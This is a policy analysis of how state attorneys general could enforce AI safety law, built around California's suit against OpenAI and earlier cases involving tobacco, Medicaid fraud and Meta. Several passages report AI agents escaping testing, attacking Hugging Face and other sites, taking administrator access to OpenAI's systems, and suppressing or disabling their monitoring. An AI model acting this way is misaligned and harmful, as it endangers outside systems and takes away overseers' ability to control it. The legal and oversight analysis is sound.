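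One reply to Nolette in Law & Liberty conceded that settlements are a poor substitute for legislation, but argued that some problems need national rules and that occasional attempts to impose them do not "ruin" federalism. Also in Law & Liberty, *They're Not the Main Culprit* disputed how much AGs had expanded federal regulation, and *State Attorneys General Didn't Start the Fire* blamed Washington instead. Nolette's response there, *State Attorneys General Remain Unsteady Allies for Federalism*, accepted that AGs were not ruining federalism single-handedly, but maintained that they had expanded national regulation far more often than they had restrained it.

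Nolette himself gives one of the better arguments on the other side. Members of both parties in Congress have repeatedly strengthened AGs by authorizing them to enforce new federal laws, protecting state laws from preemption (displacement by federal law) and funding state enforcement. This makes it hard to accuse AGs of usurping their role.

Another argument is that somebody has to act when Congress does not. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, notes that Congress had failed to pass a comprehensive data protection law and that the Federal Trade Commission's settlements served as regulation in place of one. *State Public-Law Litigation* adds that states have elections and internal checks, but concedes that AGs may not always account for disagreements among their residents.

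Researchers can check how often AGs have obtained terms that a legislature had rejected, but whether AGs should do so is a question of values. In the invented case, they could avoid most of the problem by asking for less. If the settlement only required the company to obey its own framework and let a court punish further breaches, the AGs would be enforcing a promise that California law already requires the company to keep. The outside review is much harder to defend as enforcement of that promise.

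### One company or the whole industry

Companies often argue that new rules should bind their competitors too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state and included stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement did not bind other companies, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar protections. OpenAI is now making a similar appeal, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

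The argument is self-serving but has some merit. A lab that slows down for extra safety checks may lose customers to a less careful one, and the public may be no safer. The labs can't easily solve this by themselves. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Following government rules would carry less risk of such a lawsuit.

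Plaintiffs can sue several companies at once. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sought court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could draw on public reports of incidents at more than one company. An employee usually knows about only one lab, so a case built on the employee's report will almost inevitably single out that lab.

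In the invented case this is not very unfair. The company wrote the framework itself and then broke it, and its rivals' different promises hardly excuse the breach. It would have a stronger complaint if a settlement imposed new duties, especially expensive ones.

Supporters of a single federal standard want the same rules for every company in every state. Dishman notes that giving each AG broad discretion could produce more than fifty approaches to enforcement. A frontier model is the same in Ohio and Oregon, and if it helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims could be anywhere. A specialized federal agency could also hire people who understand these models, which fifty separate offices would struggle to do.

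However, a single enforcer can fail too. According to Dishman, regulated companies press federal agencies hard to go easy on them when the public isn't paying attention, and the public cannot pay attention to misconduct that only a few employees know about. A federal standard also does not require a single enforcer. Congress set national rules for children's privacy online and let state AGs enforce them, and it could do the same for frontier AI.

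## The view that California can act alone under its older laws

California may not need Congress or a coalition. The cap limits only the penalty for violating SB 53, and the attorney general can also sue an AI company under much older, broader laws. If those laws are strong enough, an employee's warning could have serious consequences for a company even if no other state hears about it.

The main evidence for this view is *People v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit that Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face hack. He sued without any other state, relying on the UCL and California's public nuisance law.

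### What the older laws allow

To win under the UCL, the AG has to prove only that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, but an unfair practice need not break one. A statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Unlike private plaintiffs, the AG does not have to show a loss of money or property, which helps when a danger hasn't hurt anyone yet.

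In the invented case, the AG could argue that the chief executive's violation of SB 53 was also an unlawful business practice and ask a judge to order the company to stop. The penalty section of SB 53 does not provide for such an order. The company would probably reply that legislators set a maximum penalty of $1 million for exactly this conduct, and that the AG shouldn't be able to avoid that limit by citing a different statute. The AG would point to the clause in SB 53 that preserves other remedies. The AG's argument seems stronger, but SB 53 is so new that judges have had little chance to consider the question.

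The company might also say that one executive's private use of a model is not a business practice. This defense could work if he had hidden the use from everyone else, but it would be much weaker if other managers knew while the company kept telling the public that it followed its framework.

Public nuisance law deals with shared harms, such as a factory polluting a river. The AG has to show that someone unreasonably interfered with a right the public holds in common. A court can then order that person to end the nuisance and repair its effects, which lawyers call abatement. The invented case fits this law badly because a judge would ask whom the secret use had endangered, and the employee might not know.

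Older laws can also lead to terms that bind executives, who owe nothing under SB 53. In May 2026 Bonta and two county district attorneys settled with MV Realty, a Florida company that had misled homeowners into 40-year contracts. The settlement bars the company, its chief executive and its chief operating officer for five years from any business in California that requires a real estate license. The prosecutors had won a preliminary injunction about nine months after suing, so the company had to start undoing the damage long before the scheduled trial. The California Attorney General's Office gives these details, alongside another case, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026).

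The mortgage case began partly with outsiders. Two legal aid organizations gave the California attorney general's office information about how the servicer had treated homeowners during the pandemic, and the office investigated and reached a settlement. The office can therefore build a case on someone else's warning. But the company paid only $1.6 million in civil penalties, so older laws do not guarantee a sum far above SB 53's cap.

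The older laws may, however, survive a change in federal law that SB 53 would not. In November 2025, Bonta joined a coalition of 36 attorneys general who opposed a proposal in Congress to preempt state laws on AI risks. The coalition argued that states must remain free to use existing laws as well as write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A ban on state AI laws would directly threaten SB 53, but its effect on a general law about business practices would depend on the ban's wording.

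### From the hack to the lawsuit

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked it for about two and a half days in July 2026, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, after 15 other AGs had written to the company. He said his office had been involved since the start, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53.

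On September 14, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had published an analysis accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the Act requires, under the name Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

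*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers. The company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face hack had just illustrated. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the Act required little of companies. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he said, provided that they then follow them.

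OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how that work meets legal requirements. This reasonably explains why the company has two frameworks, but not why the tiers are missing. If OpenAI promised to assign them and did not, the breach is fairly easy to prove.

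Even so, the likely penalty is small. If three releases each count as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. A more aggressive AG might count every missing category separately, for twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. OpenAI could probably pay either amount without changing how it tests its models.

The Midas Project did not need an insider, because anyone could compare the framework with the documents OpenAI published for each model and see that the tiers were missing. Such a comparison could not have revealed the hypothetical chief executive's conduct, because it left no gap in a public document.

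On September 30, the day he served the subpoena on OpenAI, Bonta told a business conference that AI safety was a "top priority" for his office and that he was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*).

OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models five days earlier. It ended the pause on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI could resume whenever it liked because the pause was voluntary, but it would have needed a judge's permission if the judge had ordered the pause.

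### What California alleges

Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew the models were dangerous, and of misleading the public about how careful it was being. The first accusation supports the claims of unfairness and public nuisance, while the second is closer to an ordinary consumer protection case.

California Department of Justice lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when testing and training its models. They say the company promised strict control and constant oversight during these tests but provided neither. The company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by the danger. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

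The state says that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to other targets besides Hugging Face, including databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It also says that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. These other incidents are important to the case because a judge is more likely to order changes to a continuing practice than to punish one accident.

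Bonta also used two of OpenAI's own research reports against the company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published findings that more capable models are harder to supervise. If AGs build lawsuits from candid safety research, companies may publish less of it, and AGs would then depend even more on insiders.

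The nuisance claim rests on the danger to everyone else who uses the internet. California Attorney General Bonta's office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments." The state fears that escaped agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

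Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, abate the nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. He also wants civil penalties, which Headwaters Wire puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The state has not named Sam Altman or any other executive, but it has listed 100 unnamed defendants, as plaintiffs in California commonly do so they can add people later.

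Court orders could matter more than the money. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests continuously, or to keep experimental models off the internet until it can show that its test environment is secure. California would then regulate how a company develops a model before anyone can buy it. SB 53 lets a company write its own rules on this subject and fines it for breaking them.

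**The role of SB 53.** The front page of the complaint cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful practice behind its UCL claim. But the detailed accounts of the suit by Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, and by Boone do not mention the Act, and the main allegations do not depend on it.

The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies comes closest to SB 53. At least one of these policies is the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI could reply that its legally binding promises are in the Frontier Governance Framework. The distinction matters less under the UCL, because a false promise can deceive the public wherever the company made it.

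To explain why the case is urgent, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This is a general prediction that doesn't identify a test that went wrong or a promise the company broke. An employee with access logs could give the state much more useful evidence.

*People v. OpenAI* is good evidence that California will sue a leading AI company by itself. It is weaker evidence of how California would handle a confidential report, because OpenAI had disclosed the hack months before and journalists had covered it extensively.

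OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the hack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

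OpenAI could argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. A problem can be common to an industry and still be illegal, but this argument may help OpenAI in court, since both unfairness and nuisance depend partly on what is reasonable. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress about the ways many leading companies supervise models during tests. These companies mostly use other AI systems to monitor the models, or simply instruct the models how to behave. The state would presumably answer that the whole industry is careless, and that OpenAI had promised to do more.

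### Leverage from charity law

California also has some power over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit, and AGs make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes. When the company wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more like an ordinary business, it needed to satisfy the AGs of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

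Bonta's office investigated the plan for about a year and a half and negotiated changes to it. In October 2025 he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had made concessions to protect its charitable assets, prioritize safety and remain in California. Shopifreaks reports that the resulting agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

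This is close to a term the coalition in the invented case might demand, and two states were enough to get it. They didn't have to prove that OpenAI had broken any law. The company wanted something from them and had a strong reason to agree quickly.

The promise to stay in California may also have practical value. California can sue companies based elsewhere, as it did with MV Realty, but it can supervise a laboratory in San Francisco more easily than one that has moved to another state.

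However, the agreement did not prevent the hack nine months later. A committee that reviews models may do little about an experiment that goes wrong during development, or about an executive who uses a model without telling the committee. Still, the state told OpenAI after the restructuring that it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

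Charity law also doesn't give California similar power over a lab that started as an ordinary company. Even with OpenAI, the state had the most leverage while the restructuring was pending. If the invented company was never a nonprofit, the attorney general could ask for a safety committee only as part of a settlement, and would first need a credible lawsuit.

### The risks of relying on one office

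*People v. OpenAI* is before only one court, San Francisco Superior Court. If the judge accepts California's arguments, one order could change how OpenAI tests its models everywhere, since the company is unlikely to keep a second, less careful testing program for other states. But if the judge rejects the main claims early, California has no parallel case in another court. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have spread this risk across several courts.

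The nuisance claim is the most likely to fail. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organizations, which can sue for themselves, and that fear of future attacks on hospitals does not interfere with a public right. It can also argue that legislators considered the dangers of frontier models in 2025 and chose a narrow law that did not cover this hack, so a judge should not use a very general law to fill the gap. California's best answer is that SB 53 left the general laws in place, and that more than 80 losses of control show that a danger already exists.

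Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI includes public nuisance among its ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case will not settle the question for California, because a Florida court will decide it under Florida law and it concerns ChatGPT, a product that people use. California is asking a judge to treat experiments inside a laboratory as a nuisance, which is a bigger step.

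The UCL claim is safer, especially the part about misleading the public. California used the UCL in a similar way in May 2026, when it sued the former 23andMe for failing to protect customers' genetic data and for making misleading statements about its security. Bonta filed that suit alone, but a multistate coalition had worked with his office on the investigation since 2023. So even when California sues alone, other states may have helped collect the evidence.

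The 23andMe case was also slow. Bonta sued more than two and a half years after the company confirmed the breach, when 23andMe was already in bankruptcy court. He moved much faster against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in January 2026. Within days of opening an investigation into sexual images that people had made with its Grok model, he demanded that the company stop, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The images were already public, so his staff could see the problem directly. The suit against OpenAI came less than four months after the company announced the hack, which is quick for a technical case.

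It is hard to know how many such cases the office could handle at once. Bonta has called for "all hands on deck," and The Standard reports that he is adding expertise through a new AI oversight program. But his office is also pursuing xAI, social media companies and the Trump administration, and OpenAI can afford to contest every motion for years. If Bonta's best technical lawyers spend those years on *People v. OpenAI*, the office may not have time to examine a warning about access logs from an employee at another lab.

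The most serious problem is that the company holds the evidence. According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. State lawyers complain that they received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. They say the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. The state filed many of its allegations "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they cannot yet prove a fact from direct knowledge.

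Now that California has sued, it can use the court's rules to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can object to those demands too, and a judge will have to resolve the disputes.

An insider could help California far more than additional states could. The employee in the invented case knows that the access logs exist, which system holds them and roughly when the chief executive used the model. With that information, the AG could demand specific files and would know at once if the company had left them out. More states would not necessarily get better answers, because each would send its own subpoena and the same company would decide how to respond.

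## Whether insider evidence has moved coalitions before

If California's attorney general had an insider's evidence, other states could still help by turning it into a bigger case than California could bring alone. States have tried this before. In the 1990s, insiders gave them evidence against cigarette companies. Employees regularly report Medicaid fraud to many states at once, and a former employee's documents helped start the states' case against Meta.

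### Tobacco

In 1988, a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired the paralegal Merrell Williams to sort old documents from its client, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, which showed that people inside the company had accepted for decades that smoking was addictive and dangerous, while the company publicly denied it. In 1963, its general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

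A Kentucky judge ordered Williams in 1993 not to disclose the documents he had taken. The next spring, Williams gave them to Richard Scruggs, a private lawyer who was helping Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, prepare a lawsuit against the industry. Scruggs and Moore took them to a congressional subcommittee, and the *New York Times* began reporting on Brown & Williamson's internal papers in May 1994. Moore sued later that month to make the companies repay what Mississippi had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes that the federal and state governments fund together.

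Moore's team had worked out this legal theory before it had the documents. Individual smokers had been losing in court for forty years, largely because juries thought they had chosen to smoke, but Mississippi's taxpayers had made no such choice. Williams made it much harder for the companies to argue that they had honestly doubted the science, but he did not give Moore the idea for the case.

The second insider, Jeffrey Wigand, ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company fired him in 1993. He testified for Mississippi in November 1995, despite a confidentiality agreement and a lawsuit from his former employer. He said the company's former chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine and that lawyers had edited scientific records. The *Wall Street Journal* published the testimony in January 1996. CBS, which had held back an interview with him for fear of being sued, broadcast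 it the following month.

Williams had asked the law firm for money before he went to Scruggs, and Scruggs later helped him buy a house and find work. This made his motives look suspect, but the documents were genuine. Wigand's testimony depended more on his credibility, and the company compiled a 500-page dossier to discredit him. An AI employee who can point to access logs is in a position more like Williams's, and SB 53 also bars the employer from using a contract to block a report to California's attorney general.

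Five states had sued the tobacco industry by the end of 1995, and about 40 had done so by the middle of 1997. Wigand's testimony probably encouraged some of them, but other things changed in the same period. Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the rest of the industry in March 1996 and settled with five states. A year later it settled with 22 states and agreed to give them documents and witnesses, which made the company itself an informant. Private law firms were also offering to run states' cases in return for a share of the winnings, so an AG could join at little cost.

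Most of the written evidence came from court orders. Minnesota, which sued in August 1994, spent years forcing the companies to hand over records and obtained more than 30 million pages. A judge there also made them release about 39,000 documents they had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice. Williams's papers had already shown how closely lawyers supervised the industry's research, which probably made such confidentiality claims easier to challenge.

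Four states, including Mississippi and Minnesota, settled on their own in 1997 and 1998. The other 46 settled with the largest companies on November 23, 1998, for about $206 billion over 25 years and restrictions on advertising. The 46-state settlement came four and a half years after Williams's documents reached Mississippi and three years after Wigand's testimony.

Every state had spent money on sick smokers and could add up how much, which gave AGs a reason to join that had nothing to do with insiders. In the hypothetical case of the chief executive and the unreleased model, no state has such costs to recover.

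### Medicaid fraud

The tobacco coalition grew as attorneys general decided, one at a time, that the case was worth joining. In Medicaid fraud cases, other states join through a set procedure.

Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf. The person files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it for years while investigators work. If the case succeeds, the person normally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

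Fraud against Medicaid usually costs the states money too. About 30 of them have their own false claims laws, and the employee can include claims under all of these in a single federal complaint. Since 2009 the federal Act has expressly allowed the employee or the Justice Department to send the sealed complaint and the evidence to the authorities in each state that is a party. Every state has a Medicaid Fraud Control Unit, usually in the AG's office, and the federal government pays most of the unit's costs. The units' national association picks a team from a few states to negotiate alongside the Justice Department, and each of the other states then decides whether to accept the terms.

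David Franklin's complaint, which predates the 2009 rule, led to payments to every state. Franklin worked for a few months in 1996 at a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert. In a complaint filed that August, he alleged that its staff were persuading doctors to prescribe Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for uses regulators had not approved. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty and pay $430 million. The 50 states and the District of Columbia received $68.4 million of this for their Medicaid programs, and the company paid another $38 million to settle the states' consumer protection claims. Franklin got about $24.6 million.

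Franklin's evidence mattered more than that of Williams or Wigand because the states had no other easy way to discover the scheme. They had records of every Neurontin prescription they had paid for, but they couldn't tell from a prescription that someone had misled the doctor. Once they knew what to look for, they could estimate their losses. The case also began without press coverage because the seal forbade it. An insider's report can therefore move many states without a public scandal, although it took almost eight years in this case.

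However, the states had strong reasons to take part, since each could recover money and the Justice Department was doing much of the work. Drug companies also have an unusual reason to settle, because a fraud conviction can bar them from selling to public health programs.

The hypothetical employee could not use this route, because the chief executive's secret use of the model did not take money from Medicaid and SB 53 provides for neither a sealed complaint nor a reward. But the Medicaid procedure addresses two of the employee's problems, since other states learn about the evidence and they learn before the company has a chance to destroy it. Legislators could adopt that part of the procedure for AI without offering anyone a share of the penalty.

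### From Haugen's documents to the states' lawsuits

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), left the company in May 2021 with thousands of pages of copied internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles about the documents in September, and the one about Instagram and teenagers had the greatest effect on the states. It quoted an internal slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. On October 3 she revealed her identity on television, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

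Frances Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, told the *New York Times* that his team had given documents directly to several state AGs, including those of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont. On November 18, 2021, a bipartisan coalition announced an investigation into how Instagram affected young people. Eight states led it, including all five that Tye had named. This is the most direct evidence in these three histories linking an insider to the start of a coalition.

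In May 2021, 44 AGs had already asked Facebook in a joint letter to abandon its plan for a children's version of Instagram. NAAG credits the letter with stopping the plan, but the company did not pause it until September 27, four months after the letter and two weeks after the *Journal*'s first articles. Haugen's documents probably contributed more to the pause than the letter did.

It took almost five years to get from the first articles to a settlement:

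| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The *Journal* begins publishing Haugen's documents | September 2021 | |
| States announce a joint investigation | November 2021 | 2 months |
| 42 AGs sue Meta | October 2023 | 23 months |
| The first trial in the states' federal case begins | August 18, 2026 | 34 months |
| Meta and the states settle | August 26, 2026 | 8 days |
| Meta must have changed its products | February 2027 | 6 months |

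The states formed a coalition quickly, then investigated for almost two years. On October 24, 2023, 33 states filed a joint complaint in federal court in California, and nine other AGs brought separate suits, mostly in their own states' courts. The joint complaint accused Meta of violating state consumer protection laws by misleading the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram, and of illegally collecting data from children under 13.

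By then the states had gathered evidence well beyond what Haugen had given them. A less redacted version of the complaint, made public a month later, alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. Such an allegation is more useful in court than a slide about body image because it concerns a specific legal duty and the company's own count of its failures.

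The longest delay came after the states had sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took about a year to decide which claims could proceed. In October 2024 she narrowed the claims about the apps' design and let the main deception claims continue. The size of the coalition also created work, because Meta demanded records from agencies in the plaintiff states, such as health and education departments, and a magistrate judge ruled in 2024 that the states had to produce them.

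### The trial

According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case in Oakland on behalf of the larger group. Insiders were again important. The Daily Journal reports that the jury heard two Meta whistleblowers and a psychology expert before the parties settled. One was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, who had told the Senate in 2023 that he had emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about harm teenagers reported on Instagram. Béjar could testify about what he had told senior executives and when, which Haugen's research slides could not establish by themselves.

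On August 25 the states questioned Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, about internal documents showing that company lawyers had changed a report on teenagers' safety. He denied a cover-up and said, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. He was due back on the witness stand the next morning, but Meta had agreed to settle by then.

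Pressures other than insiders' testimony could have led Meta to settle within eight days. The two sides told the court in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that they had been negotiating for more than two years. Meta had also lost two other trials in March, and the settlement halted a separate trial that Tennessee had brought, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

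### What Meta agreed to

The states and Meta filed the proposed consent judgment on August 26, 2026, and Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day, which left outsiders little time to object. Margaret Lemos had complained that AGs mostly avoid the judicial review that class action settlements receive, but Gonzalez Rogers had to find this settlement fair and reasonable before approving it. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, she pressed the lawyers on the details and raised concerns about how Meta was handling claims of attorney-client privilege.

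Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs in the motion, but 51 attorneys general joined the settlement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. News From The States reports that Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out. Texas announced its own agreement with Meta on the same day.

Reports of the total differ because some count Texas separately. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) report up to $18 billion in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) breaks this down into up to $17.1 billion for the 51 AGs and more than $1 billion for Texas. Meta (2026) included Texas in a single agreement with 52 AGs.

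Meta will pay in yearly installments over ten years. Only about 70 percent of the money is certain, or $12.7 billion by the company's figures, which include Texas. The other $5.3 billion depends equally on YouTube and TikTok. Meta will pay half of it for each company that adopts similar limits for teenagers and pays a matching sum. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) also lists Snap, but Meta's statement names only YouTube and TikTok.

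If YouTube and TikTok both agreed, the states would collect almost $16 billion more, counting all three payments. This gives the states a large financial incentive to pursue those two companies next. It partly answers the complaint that a settlement with one company leaves its competitors free to carry on, but it also means that Meta has paid attorneys general to go after its rivals.

The main changes to Facebook and Instagram are for users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the following, among others:

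- a default limit of two hours a day, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- an option to see a feed that an algorithm has not personalized
- a response within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- stronger checks to find children who are under 13 or have lied about their age.

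If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the nighttime block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has committed to the time limit and the nighttime block for only five years unless its competitors join. The company has six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

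Some attorneys general made the terms sound stricter than they are. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta* calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap," although a parent can remove it and direct messages do not count toward it.

Meta said the protections would apply "in participating US states and territories," so teenagers in Florida and New Mexico may not get them. Supporters of coalitions argue that companies usually apply a settlement everywhere, but Meta's limit is a large exception. A company can fairly easily give an app different settings in different states. An AI lab would find it harder to vary its internal rules by state, because its executives use the same unreleased model wherever its customers live.

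Two terms could serve as models for a settlement with an AI lab. The first bars Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, so a false statement could now breach a court order. The second requires an independent auditor to test Meta's compliance every year for five years. The auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns directly to the AGs. SB 53 requires no audits, but the coalition obtained them from a company far larger than most AI labs. Reaching the settlement took almost five years, even though the coalition had a strong case.

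### Other cases against Meta

Several other outcomes are easy to confuse with the coalition's settlement:

- On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for enabling child sexual exploitation, in a case that the state's AG brought alone, as CGTN (2026) reported.
- The next day, Meta and Google lost a separate trial. Snap and TikTok had settled that case beforehand on undisclosed terms.
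- Texas will receive its payment of more than $1 billion under its own agreement, which Klibanoff (2026), in *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case*, describes.
- A California court signed a $50 million judgment about the data that outside developers can get from Facebook, according to PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls*. That case was about privacy rather than addiction.

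According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts are also continuing, and the coalition's settlement does not directly affect them.

New Mexico's case is the most useful comparison. Its AG sued in December 2023, six weeks after the coalition, without waiting for other states, and won a verdict five months before the coalition settled. Investigators had set up accounts that appeared to be children's and recorded what adults sent them. The jury awarded New Mexico more than the $353 million the settlement guarantees Virginia, which has about four times as many people. But a single verdict can be appealed, and the coalition obtained detailed changes to the apps for almost the whole country.

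### What Haugen's evidence needed

Haugen's documents had some effects within weeks and others only after years. Facebook paused its children's app after two weeks, and the states opened their investigation after two months. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, three years after the disclosures and a year after the lawsuits. That was a real change, but a voluntary one. The states did not get enforceable promises until August 2026. A remedy that took as long for an AI lab might arrive several generations of models too late, since the *Journal* published its first article more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

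Attorneys general can respond much faster if they ask for less. In 2025, they responded within two weeks after journalists revealed Meta's internal rules for chatbots, but only with a letter.

Early press coverage of Haugen's evidence put pressure on Facebook and showed AGs in every state that voters cared. The five states that received documents from Haugen's lawyers might have investigated without the coverage, but dozens of others would have had less reason to join them.

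The states also had victims, and every AG's voters included parents who could describe what had happened to their children. The hypothetical case has no victims, so a coalition would have to form around a danger and a broken promise. There is no example of AGs doing that in these three histories.

The states also needed the power to make Meta produce its records. Haugen had thousands of pages, but she had left the company two years before the states sued, and they needed newer evidence and a fuller record of what executives knew. The invented employee has seen only some logs and a few messages, so California would depend even more on subpoenas and court orders. A single state can use these, as Minnesota did against the tobacco companies.

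An insider may nevertheless be more important in an AI case than in Meta's, because investigators cannot use a model that the company has never released. New Mexico's investigators could learn a good deal about Instagram by opening an account and waiting for messages.

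## What followed the 2025 letters to AI companies

In August 2025 a news story disclosed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, and every attorney general could read it the same day. Frances Haugen's lawyer, by contrast, had given her internal Meta documents privately to a few states. Eleven days after the story, 44 AGs sent a joint letter to 13 AI companies, and in December 42 AGs sent a second one. By late November 2026, Florida, California and the eight states that filed together in October had sued OpenAI. Several of the later steps had causes of their own, although the order of events makes the letters look like the start of a campaign.

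### Meta's rules for chatbots

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," was more than 200 pages long and set out what Meta's staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on August 14, 2025, that it allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

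Horwitz did not say who supplied the document. 404 Media described it as leaked in *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, so the source was probably an employee or a contractor.

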